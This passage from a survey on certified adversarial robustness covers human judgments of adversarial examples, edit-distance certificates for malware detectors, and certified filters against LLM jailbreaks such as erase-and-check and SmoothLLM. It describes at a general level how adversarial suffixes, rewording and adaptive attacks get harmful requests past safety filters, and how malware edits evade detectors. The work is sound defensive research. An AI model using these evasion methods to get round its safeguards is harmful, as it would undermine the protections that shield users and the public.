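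In 39% of those 727 cases, most raters gave the same "wrong" answer as the model. The formal test was too harsh in these cases because it counted the model's agreement with people as failure. Excluding the 727 images raised the model's score to 79.49%. Three raters from the researchers' own team are weak evidence for an exact figure, and many of the images may have been hard to classify even before they were altered. Fort (2025) describes a similar but informal result in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. A lecture audience choosing from a short list mostly took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, with the alterations again within 8/255.

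For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Both are far beyond the certified radii of 0.5 to 3 in the previous section, so this objection probably doesn't apply to a certificate for a photograph of a goldfinch. Random noise of the same L2 size was invisible in both pictures, so spot checks with random noise would suggest that the label never changes inside a ball of that size, even though an attacker could easily change it.

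Small or faint objects are a greater worry. Suppose an object differs from its background by 0.2 in each colour channel. Adding or erasing one pixel of it contributes 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 to the squared L2 distance, so a radius of 3 covers 75 pixels, a patch of roughly nine by eight. A distant pedestrian at dusk could be that small and faint. If a car's vision system were certified at radius 3 to answer "clear road" on a picture of the empty road, it would be guaranteed to give the same answer with the pedestrian there. Avoiding this error requires the model to be sensitive to a small change, which a certificate of stability cannot provide.

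Robust training also doesn't give a model the same categories as people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be near 50%, because each choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair. Seventeen other robust models, which weren't used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

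In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the number of dimensions in which images can vary while a network still assigns them to one class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. It was lower for more robust networks, but even for the most robust it remained far above the number for photographs. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap with human perception, since people also recognize drawings and other pictures that are not photographs.

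### Altered text

Researchers who attack text classifiers often replace words with supposed synonyms, assume that the meaning stays the same, and count the attack as a success if the classifier changes its answer. One such attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

That example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which asked people whether two synonym attacks preserved meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. The researchers then tightened one attack's limits on word and sentence similarity until people agreed, on average, that its changes to short film reviews preserved meaning. They also added a grammar check, which made little difference. The attack's success rate on those reviews fell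 from 86.6% to 10.6%, so most of the original successes relied on a loose definition of "same meaning". The stricter limits probably also block some harmless rewordings, so the classifier's true failure rate may be higher than 10.6%.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study with 378 participants and nine attacks. Participants labeled reviews as positive or negative, and their labels differed from the original on 28.14% of the altered reviews. But they also disagreed with the recorded label on 11.22% of unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Depending on the attack, people gave the original label to between 55.4% and 87.5% of the altered texts. They also recognized 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer, which matters if an attacker needs the text to look natural.

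In this study, people gave the original label to 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, the attack that Morris and colleagues rated at 3.28. That share was not significantly lower than for unaltered reviews. The two results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. Whether such a change is harmless depends on what the classifier is for.

### Distances fitted to human perception

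Some researchers have tried to replace Lp norms with distances learned from people's judgments. They show people a reference image and two alternatives, ask which alternative looks more like the reference, and train a network to predict the answers. DreamSim, a leading distance of this kind, compares the features that several large vision networks extract from each image.

Attackers can also fool a learned distance. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a distance based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The distance agreed with people on 85.1% of comparisons, but on none when an attacker could change the reference image by 4/255 per pixel. After robust training, it agreed on 91.1% of ordinary comparisons and 71.8% under attack. A threat model built on this distance would still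 misjudge many of the images an attacker would choose. Croce and colleagues also note that LipSim, a learned distance with a certificate, matches people's judgments less well on ordinary images.

People's judgments of similarity also depend on what they are comparing. A change of background may not matter for naming a bird, but it may matter a great deal for working out where a photograph was taken. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) notes that people have difficulty giving consistent similarity scores, so it asks them to compare images by one aspect at a time, such as lighting, pose or background. *CLPIPS* (2026) finds that current similarity measures do not reproduce the judgments of particular users or those needed for particular tasks.

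*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses class labels instead of similarity judgments. Its measure, Projected Displacement, rates a change to a photograph by how far it moves the photograph in any direction towards images of another class, relative to the distance at which the correct label would change. Heavy blur can therefore get a low rating despite a large Lp norm. The exact version requires knowing where the correct label changes in every direction, which amounts to having a perfect classifier, much as Lemma 4 would suggest.

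The practical version uses 50 training images from each class and assumes that the label changes halfway to each one. On ImageNet, it separated common distortions, such as blur and noise, from changes of class about as well as DreamSim did. But Muthukumar and colleagues changed the class by replacing the whole photograph with another, which is a much cruder change than adding a few grey strokes to turn a 3 into a 5.

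## Edit distance: a certificate for malware detection

Antivirus products try to recognize malware, software written to do harm, before anyone runs it. Many now use machine learning, and some of their models read a file's raw bytes. An attacker wants to alter a malicious program so that it still works but the model classifies it as harmless. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to this problem. It assumes an attacker who may know everything about the detector and has unlimited computing power, but can make only a limited number of edits to the file.

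Lp distances don't suit bytes, because bytes with close values can have opposite meanings, whereas pixels with close values look alike. On ordinary PC processors, for example, 116 can begin the instruction "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". An Lp ball also contains fractional values such as 116.3, which a byte cannot take.

Lp distances also compare two inputs position by position, so the inputs must have the same length. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one place and the Lp distance to the original is undefined, but the edit distance is 1. Most earlier certificates for this kind of data covered only substitutions, so they did not apply if an attacker inserted even one byte.

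### Voting on fragments of a file

RS-Del deletes each byte of a file independently with probability p_del and joins the remaining bytes, whereas Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to an image. The base classifier then labels the shortened file. RS-Del repeats this 1,000 times to find the label with the most votes and 4,000 more times to put a lower bound on that label's share of the vote. The researchers used MalConv, a neural network for raw bytes, as the base classifier and trained it on files shortened in the same way.

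In the main experiment p_del was 99.5%, so each vote used about 0.5% of the file, or about 1,250 scattered bytes of a 250,000-byte file. Over 1,000 votes, more than 99% of the bytes appear in at least one fragment. Huang and colleagues suggest that the votes are still accurate because some clues survive heavy deletion, such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, and evidence repeated in several places in the file.

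### Why deletion covers every kind of edit

The proof links the votes on two files through their longest common subsequence, the longest series of bytes that appears in the same order in both, though not necessarily side by side. For "form" and "farms" it is "frm". Random deletion can reduce both words to "frm" by removing the "o" from the first and the "a" and "s" from the second. Any further deletions can leave the same fragments of either word, and the base classifier must give identical fragments the same label. An attacker's insertions, deletions and substitutions all leave a common subsequence, and deletion alone can reduce both files to it, so RS-Del doesn't need to insert or substitute bytes itself.

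Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. The random deletion removes all r of them with probability p_del^r, and the fragments that remain are equally likely for both files. In the other cases at least one replaced byte survives, and nothing is known about how the label might change. Let μ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote for the original file. In the worst case, every fragment with a surviving replaced byte voted for the winner before the attack and votes against it afterwards. The winner's share is then still at least

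μ − 1 + p_del^r.

Insertions and deletions can't lower this bound further than the same number of substitutions, because a substitution both removes an original byte and adds a new one. If ν is the share that the label needs to win, the label is safe while the bound is at least ν. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log(p_del)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. It is a radius in edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance.

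With two labels and no preference between them, ν is 0.5. If μ = 0.99 and p_del = 0.995, the radius is log(0.51) / log(0.995) = 134.3, or 134 edits after rounding down. Even with μ = 1, it would be only 138. The guarantee may be weaker than necessary, because Huang and colleagues could not apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to edit distance and used a looser bound. Checking every altered file would be infeasible, since more than 10^308 files lie within 128 edits.

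### Accuracy and file size

On Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, the smoothed detector had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. Each certificate had 95% confidence, lower than the 99.9% used for ImageNet. The median radius was 137 bytes, just below the maximum of 138, so the vote on a typical file was nearly unanimous. A much larger radius would require a higher deletion rate. At a rate of 99.9%, the median radius rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy on unaltered files fell to 83.7%.

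At 99.5%, accuracy on unaltered files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the same network without smoothing. Smoothing weakened malware detection more than this difference indicates. With false alarms held at 0.5%, the share of malware the detector missed rose from 1.8% to 6.8%. An attacker with many malicious programs could get about one in fifteen past the smoothed detector without editing any of them.

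The median radius was 0.0555% of the file's size, which implies a typical file of about 250 kilobytes. On VTFeed, a larger dataset of files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal, the typical file was about twice that size and the results were worse. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%, which limits certificates to 68 bytes. Huang and colleagues did not report higher deletion rates on VTFeed, so it has no result comparable to the 91%.

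Attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious, so a detector can give up some protection against that. Setting ν to 0.05 for the malicious label, so that 5% of the votes are enough to call a file malicious, raised the median radius to 578 bytes for malicious files and cut it to 10 for harmless ones. The detector still missed about 7% of malware. Another version, which deletes whole machine instructions instead of bytes, had a median radius of 137 instructions, each of which may contain several bytes.

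### Distance as a measure of the attacker's effort

Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance approximates the effort required for an attack that makes a series of local edits, each of which keeps the program working. Its edit distance grows roughly in line with the number of steps, so the attacker has a reason to keep it low. Huang and colleagues don't argue that malware authors need their changes to be small.

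They also checked a sample of files with YARA, a tool that searches for byte patterns written by analysts. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with an edit of that size. This is good evidence that small edits matter against hand-written rules, but the paper's tests of published attacks on learned detectors are less encouraging. The table shows the share of malicious Sleipnir2 files that each attack got past the detector.

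| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive fields in the file header | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| Unused bytes in the file header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Position of blocks of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Adds content from harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

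The two attacks with edits small enough for a 128-byte certificate to cover rarely worked on the ordinary detector. The three that did work made edits more than 100 times larger than the certified radius. Smoothing helped against these too, but only sometimes. On VTFeed, the attack that adds harmless content succeeded every time against the smoothed detector, compared with 76.2% of the time against the ordinary one. (These tests used a deletion rate of 97%, where certificates can't exceed 22 bytes.) Huang and colleagues suspect that such large additions outweigh the signs of malice.

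Adding two megabytes to a file takes an attacker little more effort than adding two kilobytes, because a program does the copying. Edit distance therefore measures effort only for attacks that build up from small steps, not for those that rewrite the file. Anyone with a program's source code can compile it with different settings, and anyone with the finished file can compress or encrypt it. Either method can change most of the bytes without changing what the program does. Huang and colleagues accept that some attacks fall outside their threat model and present it as a step towards a realistic one.

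Later certificates use measures other than edit distance. Gibert (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, addresses inserted blocks, to which earlier smoothing defences were still vulnerable. The method divides a file into chunks so that an inserted block affects only a limited number of them. The certificate holds with certainty, but only for blocks up to a stated size. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) addresses malware that rewrites its own code. It certifies a classifier that uses features extracted from the program instead of raw bytes. Such a certificate could cover a complete rewrite if it changes the features only slightly.

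### What makes a file malicious

Whether a program steals passwords depends on what it does when it runs. This is a firmer standard than opinion about an image, since people can disagree about whether a smudged digit is a 3 or a 5. The experiments only approximated that standard. For VTFeed, a file counted as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. The dataset excludes every file in between, which presumably removes many of the hardest cases. For Sleipnir2, the researchers took the harmless files from a fresh Windows installation with more than 300 software packages and assumed that they were safe.

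RS-Del also never runs the program, and it couldn't, because it deletes most of the bytes first. Like the digit classifier, it can therefore be certified to give the same answer after the correct label has changed. Huang and colleagues note that the ball around a malicious file includes files that are broken or harmless, but they say this isn't a problem because it only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. That is reasonable for malicious files, where the usual result is a false alarm about a program that no longer works.

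The problem is more serious for harmless files. Suppose an updater downloads a program from its maker's web address and runs it. An attacker could replace that address with their own in far fewer than 128 edits, and the updater would then install malware. If the original updater has a certificate for "harmless" with a radius of 128, the detector is guaranteed to classify the altered version as harmless too. Lowering the threshold for "malicious" cut the median radius for harmless files to 10 bytes, which reduces this risk.

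An attacker may need only one infected computer to take over a company's network. To rule that out, the detector would need to catch the 6.8% of malware it missed without any attack, and the guarantee would need to cover rewritten files.

### From bytes to words

Some of the same researchers extended the method to text in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), deleting words instead of bytes. They tested it on film reviews averaging 231 words, which the model had to label positive or negative. At a deletion rate of 90%, each vote used about 23 words of an average review. Accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% without smoothing, and the median certified radius was two words. For spam emails of similar length, accuracy hardly changed and the median radius was six words, the maximum possible at that deletion rate.

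Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognizable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length. This makes the proof harder, because an insertion changes the deletion rate as well as the text. At comparable settings, the average radius rose from 2.35 to 2.86 words for film reviews and from 5.03 to 6.25 for spam, with almost no loss of accuracy. With more deletion, the average radius reached 4.26 words for reviews, at 85.3% accuracy, and 11.58 for spam, at 97.7%.

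The paper's main claim is that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra word of radius multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, so a gain of about five words is enough to produce that increase. Real attacks can easily change more words than that. In a test on 200 film reviews, the word-replacement attack TextFooler cut the new method's accuracy from 86% to 48.5%.

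Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certified text classifiers against edits without using random deletion. They limited how much one edited character can change a network's scores, which extends the Lipschitz approach from images to text. On a benchmark of news articles sorted by topic, they certified 38.8% of articles against one character edit and 13.9% against two.

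In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) save computation by replacing the full certificate with a check that gives a weaker guarantee. They tune the check on sample inputs to limit how often it approves an input whose label an attacker has changed, for example to at most 5% of the time on average. They apply this method to edit distance as well as to images. The guarantee holds even if the attacker alters each input in the worst allowed way, but only if the original inputs are a representative sample. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which file or email to start from.

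All these certificates for text share the weakness of the digit certificate, because a single word can reverse the correct label. A classifier certified as "positive" on "This film is worth seeing", at a radius of one word or more, must also label "This film is not worth seeing" as positive. Huang and colleagues made the same point in 2023 with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". At a deletion rate of 90%, "not" and "worth" both survive in only 1% of fragments, so the negation can hardly affect the vote.

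This matters less for spam, because adding a few words to an advertisement seldom stops it from being one. It also matters less for a long review that gives its opinion several times. Short texts are more difficult. The 2025 method sets a minimum deletion rate so that they don't receive a radius of zero, but zero may be the right radius for a five-word opinion.

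## Certified filters for harmful prompts

Certificates for text are weakest where one added word can reverse the correct label. Harmful requests are less exposed to this problem, because a request for bomb-making instructions is still harmful after someone adds twenty words of gibberish. Automated searches can find gibberish that makes a language model answer such requests. In response, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that builds on a safety filter, which is a program that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the language model answers it.

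The attacker in this threat model starts with a harmful prompt and may add up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) of any kind, but may not change or remove the original ones. The attacker may know everything about the filter. The attack succeeds if the filter labels the altered prompt safe.

### Deleting what the attacker added

Erase-and-check first runs the filter on the whole prompt. It then deletes up to d tokens in every way that matches the threat model and runs the filter on each remainder. If the filter flags anything, erase-and-check rejects the prompt. The proof takes three lines:

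1. Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let the attacker add at most d tokens to it.
2. One of the deletions removes exactly the added tokens and leaves P.
3. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check rejects the attacker's prompt.

The procedure tries every possibility for which tokens the attacker added, so they don't have to be identified in advance. If the filter's answers are partly random, the probability that the procedure rejects the altered prompt is at least the probability that the filter flags the original prompt P.

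Edit-distance smoothing also deletes parts of the input, but it takes a vote, whereas this filter needs only one flag to reject a prompt. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote can't certify against added endings longer than about half of d. If d is 20 and the attacker adds 12 tokens, 12 of the 21 texts that the filter reads still contain some of the ending, and they could outvote the other nine.

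The single-flag rule protects in only one direction. An attacker can easily make a safe prompt look harmful, but Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want their own safe request rejected. That is reasonable for a person typing into a chatbot, but less convincing for an assistant that reads emails or web pages, where a stranger could plant a harmful sentence to stop it from working.

### Counting the checks

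The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Kumar and colleagues consider three cases, shown here for a prompt that is 50 tokens long when the filter receives it.

| What the attacker may add | Checks for d = 3 | Checks for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An ending | 4 | 21 |
| One block of tokens anywhere | 148 | 811 |
| Scattered tokens | 20,876 | about 114 trillion |

If adversarial tokens can appear only at the end of a prompt, the procedure checks the full prompt and the d versions with 1 to d tokens removed from the end. If they can appear anywhere, it has to check every version with up to d tokens removed. For a 50-token prompt and d = 3, that means 20,876 checks, made up of the full prompt, 50 versions with one token removed, 1,225 with two and 19,600 with three.

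Running times grow in the same way. With a small, fast filter, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took about 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens and 28 seconds for six. The test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need about 167 million checks to cover three scattered tokens.

Kumar and colleagues knew of no real attack that scatters its tokens through the prompt, but included such attacks to show that the method could handle them. They also tried faster versions that check only some of the remainders. Checking a random 30% caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in one test, but this version has no certificate because it may skip the remainder that contains only the original harmful prompt.

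### A certificate inherits the filter's errors

Kumar and colleagues tested erase-and-check with two filters on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. The first filter was Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on 400 of the harmful requests and 400 safe ones. The certified detection rate was 92% with Llama 2 on all 520 requests, and 100% with DistilBERT on the 120 it had not seen in training.

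Each certified rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which the proof extends to every allowed addition, so computing it required no attacks. The rates are therefore the same for all three attack types and for any d, though a larger d makes the filter slower and causes more false alarms.

Erase-and-check still makes the filter much harder to evade. When Kumar and colleagues ran an automated attack on DistilBERT alone, adding 12 tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check, no ending of up to d tokens can get any of those 120 requests past the filter.

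An attacker doesn't have to alter a prompt that the filter already misses. Llama 2 missed 8% of the requests, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is ineffective for that share. Erase-and-check may still catch some of these requests by flagging what remains after it erases tokens, but this isn't guaranteed. DistilBERT missed none in 120 tests, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence.

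Even that bound applies only to requests like those in AdvBench, which are short and blunt, typically something like "Create a video tutorial that teaches how to commit fraud." The safe prompts, written by ChatGPT, cover topics such as Marie Curie's life and the advantages of solar energy. Telling them apart is much easier than deciding whether a question about fatal drug doses comes from a nurse or a poisoner.

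### Rejecting harmless prompts

A filter that flags every prompt would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the certified rate means little without the error rate on safe prompts. When set to protect against adversarial endings of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. These rates were measured on test prompts and are not guaranteed for other prompts.

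A service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly reject 30,000 of them at a 3% error rate. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that false alarms are still a problem for some newer filters, although the best ones do well.

Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of remainders, and these errors were independent, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts and 20,876 checks would reject almost all of them. But the errors are far from independent, because the remainders of one prompt resemble each other. DistilBERT, which was trained partly on shortened safe prompts, still accepted 99.2% of safe prompts when the procedure deleted up to six scattered tokens, which takes thousands of checks per prompt. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster. Experiments that deleted single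 blocks went only up to 12 tokens.

Some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself. Consider the harmless request "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb shelter". Deleting the last word leaves a request from AdvBench, so if the filter flags that request, erase-and-check has to reject the harmless one too. The certified digit classifier had the same problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that an ending of 20 tokens can also make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A wrong refusal usually does much less harm than a harmful answer, so these false alarms may be acceptable, but they become more common as d increases.

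### Requests outside the certificate

An attacker can avoid the certificate by rewording the request. The reworded request is a different harmful prompt, and the guarantee covers it only if the filter flags it as harmful. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the original tokens, so misspelling one word takes the prompt outside the certified set. Kumar and colleagues suggest studying such changes in future work.

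Erase-and-check also never examines the model's output. A prompt that looks safe can still lead to a harmful output, so other researchers try to bound the probability of harmful outputs directly.

Erase-and-check also certifies only one prompt at a time, which leaves a gap for long conversations. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each turn is guaranteed safe with a probability of 95%, the guarantee for ten turns falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. They derive better bounds by assuming that a safe conversation tends to stay safe, and they estimate the strength of this tendency from samples. Their formal guarantee still covers only small edits to each message, not a gradual change of meaning over several turns.

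Filters also have theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some contrived language models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

### SmoothLLM: assuming that attacks are fragile

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead builds on the observation that the gibberish endings found by automated search are fragile. Randomly replacing 10% of an ending's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

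SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the language model's answers. A judge then decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the harmless answers. The defence relies on the random changes to make the attack fail in most copies. In tests on two open models, using more than six copies cut the success rate of one automated attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

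The guarantee assumes that the attack is what Robey and colleagues call "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if and only if at least k characters of its ending change. Let α be the probability that the random changes alter at least k of those characters in one copy, making the attack fail there. SmoothLLM blocks the attack if it fails in at least half of the copies. With α = 0.9 and ten copies, the chance of blocking it, calculated from the binomial distribution, is more than 99.9%.

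Robey and colleagues describe the assumption as a simplification. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it in November 2025 and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. They therefore allow exceptions, assuming only that an attack survives k or more changes with a probability of at most ε. The chance that it fails in one copy is then at least

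α ≥ (1 − ε) × (the probability that at least k characters of the ending change).

In one worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character ending written by the attacker, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random in each copy of the prompt. The example assumes that the attack fails with a probability of at least 95% when six or more characters of the ending change (k = 6, ε = 0.05). At least six changes fall in the ending with a probability of 97.8%, so the attack fails in each copy with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. With ten copies, the calculated chance of blocking the attack is above 99.99%, which exceeds the 95% target.

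That figure depends almost entirely on ε. The same calculation guarantees only about 60% with ε = 0.5 and about 3% with ε = 0.8.

Using an average for ε is also a problem, because the definition applies to each individual ending. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from success rates across many attack prompts. Suppose that 5% of endings survive any change and the other 95% survive none. Averaging would give ε = 0.05, but no number of copies would stop the 5% that always survive.

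### Attacks that nobody has seen yet

Either version of the assumption is easy to test on a known attack. If the attack never works in 1,000 random alterations of at least k characters, the rule of three puts ε below 0.3% for that ending and that model. This result doesn't carry over to new attacks, because an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look specifically for prompts that survive the changes. A real guarantee requires the ε for the worst possible attack, which no sample of past attacks can bound from above.

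Kumarappan and Mehrotra accept part of this point. Their calculation assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes, and they recommend repeating the measurements for each combination of model and attack. They also found that attacks that reword a request persuasively survive character changes better than gibberish does, as one would expect, since a plain sentence with a few typos keeps its meaning. A model that reads garbled text well may therefore be harder to protect this way.

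Erase-and-check assumes only that the filter flags the original harmful prompt. Running the filter once on a prompt shows whether it does. If it does, the guarantee covers every allowed addition to that prompt, including those no attacker has tried. But nobody can list all harmful prompts in advance, so an unseen attack may start from a prompt on which the filter was never checked.

Robey and colleagues designed an attack against SmoothLLM itself, and it was no stronger than the ordinary version. But Chen and colleagues warn that random changes can hinder an attacker's search without removing the weaknesses, so a failed attack is poor evidence of robustness. Their stronger attack lowered the refusal rate under SmoothLLM to between 62% and 68% on three models. Some of the answers that were not counted as refusals may still have been harmless, because the test checked only for refusal wording,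 and Robey and colleagues had noticed that models often answer badly garbled prompts by saying the question makes no sense.

### Certificates without that assumption

Chen and colleagues also calculated what random changes can guarantee without assumptions about the attack. They used the changes with a model that labels prompts harmful or safe, and computed the worst case over all replacements of a given number of tokens. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius on AdvBench was 2.02 tokens. With a smaller Llama 3 model and an attacker who could change only a region at the end of the prompt, it was 6.41. Both radii are much smaller than the 20 added tokens that erase-and-check can handle, but the GPT-4o radius covers replacements anywhere in the prompt, which erase-and-check does not.

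Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens from the model in each of many samples of a prompt, then take a majority vote on whether the prompt is harmful. They report that this cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But their printed formula for the certified radius appears to give too large a value. If 99% of the votes are correct before the attack, the formula allows a certificate when only slightly more than 1% of the samples hide all the attacker's tokens. The attack could then flip the votes on all the other samples and change the majority. A valid certificate would require about 51% of the samples to hide those tokens.

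Both methods still depend on the underlying model's classification of what is harmful, so the next step would be to prove that the filter itself is correct. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted this for three filters they had trained to detect toxic text. No formula defines "harmful" for text, so they worked with the list of numbers that represents the input just before each filter's final decision. They drew boxes around these representations for 10,000 known toxic texts and calculated whether the filter would flag every point inside.

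None of the filters passed, although the best had classified 98.5% of 200 test examples correctly. The filters had already missed some of the known toxic texts, and any box that contains a missed text must fail. Some other points in the boxes may not correspond to any real text. Kezins and colleagues also fitted a probability distribution to the toxic examples and calculated that the filters would flag 55% to 90% of it at their normal settings. Even a perfect result would have covered only the kinds of harm in the sample, which contained toxic language but no requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

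## The bird-or-bicycle contest and its human judges

None of these certificates covers an attacker who may submit any input. In 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues published their critique of small-change attacks, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that allowed such attackers and had people judge whether each attack worked. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) gave the contest's goal as zero confident errors.

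A defender submits a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for each image. Attackers receive the model, its code and its training code, and may submit any image of a bird or a bicycle. They can photograph one, render it in 3D, edit pictures together or use an image generator. An attack succeeds if every judge sees one of the two objects and the model confidently labels the image as the other. A single successful attack breaks the defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize pool. Attackers share the other half.

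The task is deliberately easy. People can label almost any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and ordinary models already score perfectly on ordinary test photographs, so any failures would be due to the attacker and not to the task's difficulty. But the task is still too hard for a hand-written program without machine learning.

### What the rules are for

An image made from scratch has no existing label, so people have to supply one. Under the contest rules, at least three judges say whether the image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. A judge who answers "definitely yes" must also be confident that no other judge will answer "no". An image counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other, which excludes random noise and pictures of a bird riding a bicycle. Brown and Olsson wanted to make the contest as easy as possible for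 defenders, so that nobody could blame a defeat on unfair test images.

Requiring a unanimous vote sometimes excludes a valid image. If each of three judges independently had a 5% chance of doubting a valid image, all three would accept it 86% of the time (0.95³). A wrong rejection does an attacker little harm, because they can submit a similar image the next day. Wrongly accepting an image could make a defender lose the prize, so defenders may appeal to a review board. The board would also re-examine every rejected image before awarding the prize.

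The judges' instructions allow fewer images than "any image" suggests. The bird or bicycle must take up at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or outside the frame. It must also be real or a photorealistic rendering, not a toy or a drawing. These conditions prevent arguments about labels but also exclude many of the cases that matter most for safety. For example, an equivalent rule for a car's vision system would exclude images of a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van.

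Abstention makes the goal feasible. Nobody knew how to build a model that recognizes every obvious bird, but a model might be able to detect that a picture is strange and decline to answer. The rules allow a defence to abstain on every image that attackers send. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the organizers planned to test it on a private set of ordinary photographs, where it must answer at least 80% and get all of those answers right.

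A defence could therefore win within the rules by abstaining on anything that doesn't look like a typical photograph from the dataset. That would be a real achievement, but it would show only that the model can detect unfamiliar pictures, and not whether it can classify them. Detecting them may be enough for a system that can pass difficult cases to a person, but not for a car that has to decide at once whether to brake.

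### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the images. Brown and colleagues published the scores on the project's page. The table shows three of the entries, with each model's accuracy on the 80% of images where it was most confident.

| Entry | Rotations and shifts | Small L-infinity changes | Small L2 changes |
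|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network, September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness, as the organizers knew. Their 2018 proposal included a defence, a few lines of code long, that stopped both pixel attacks completely. It added random noise to each picture and reported the winning class without a confidence score. The underlying network was as easy to fool as before, but these attacks could no longer get the information they needed to find its errors. The defence did not work against the rotation-and-shift attack, because that attack simply tries many rotations and shifts.

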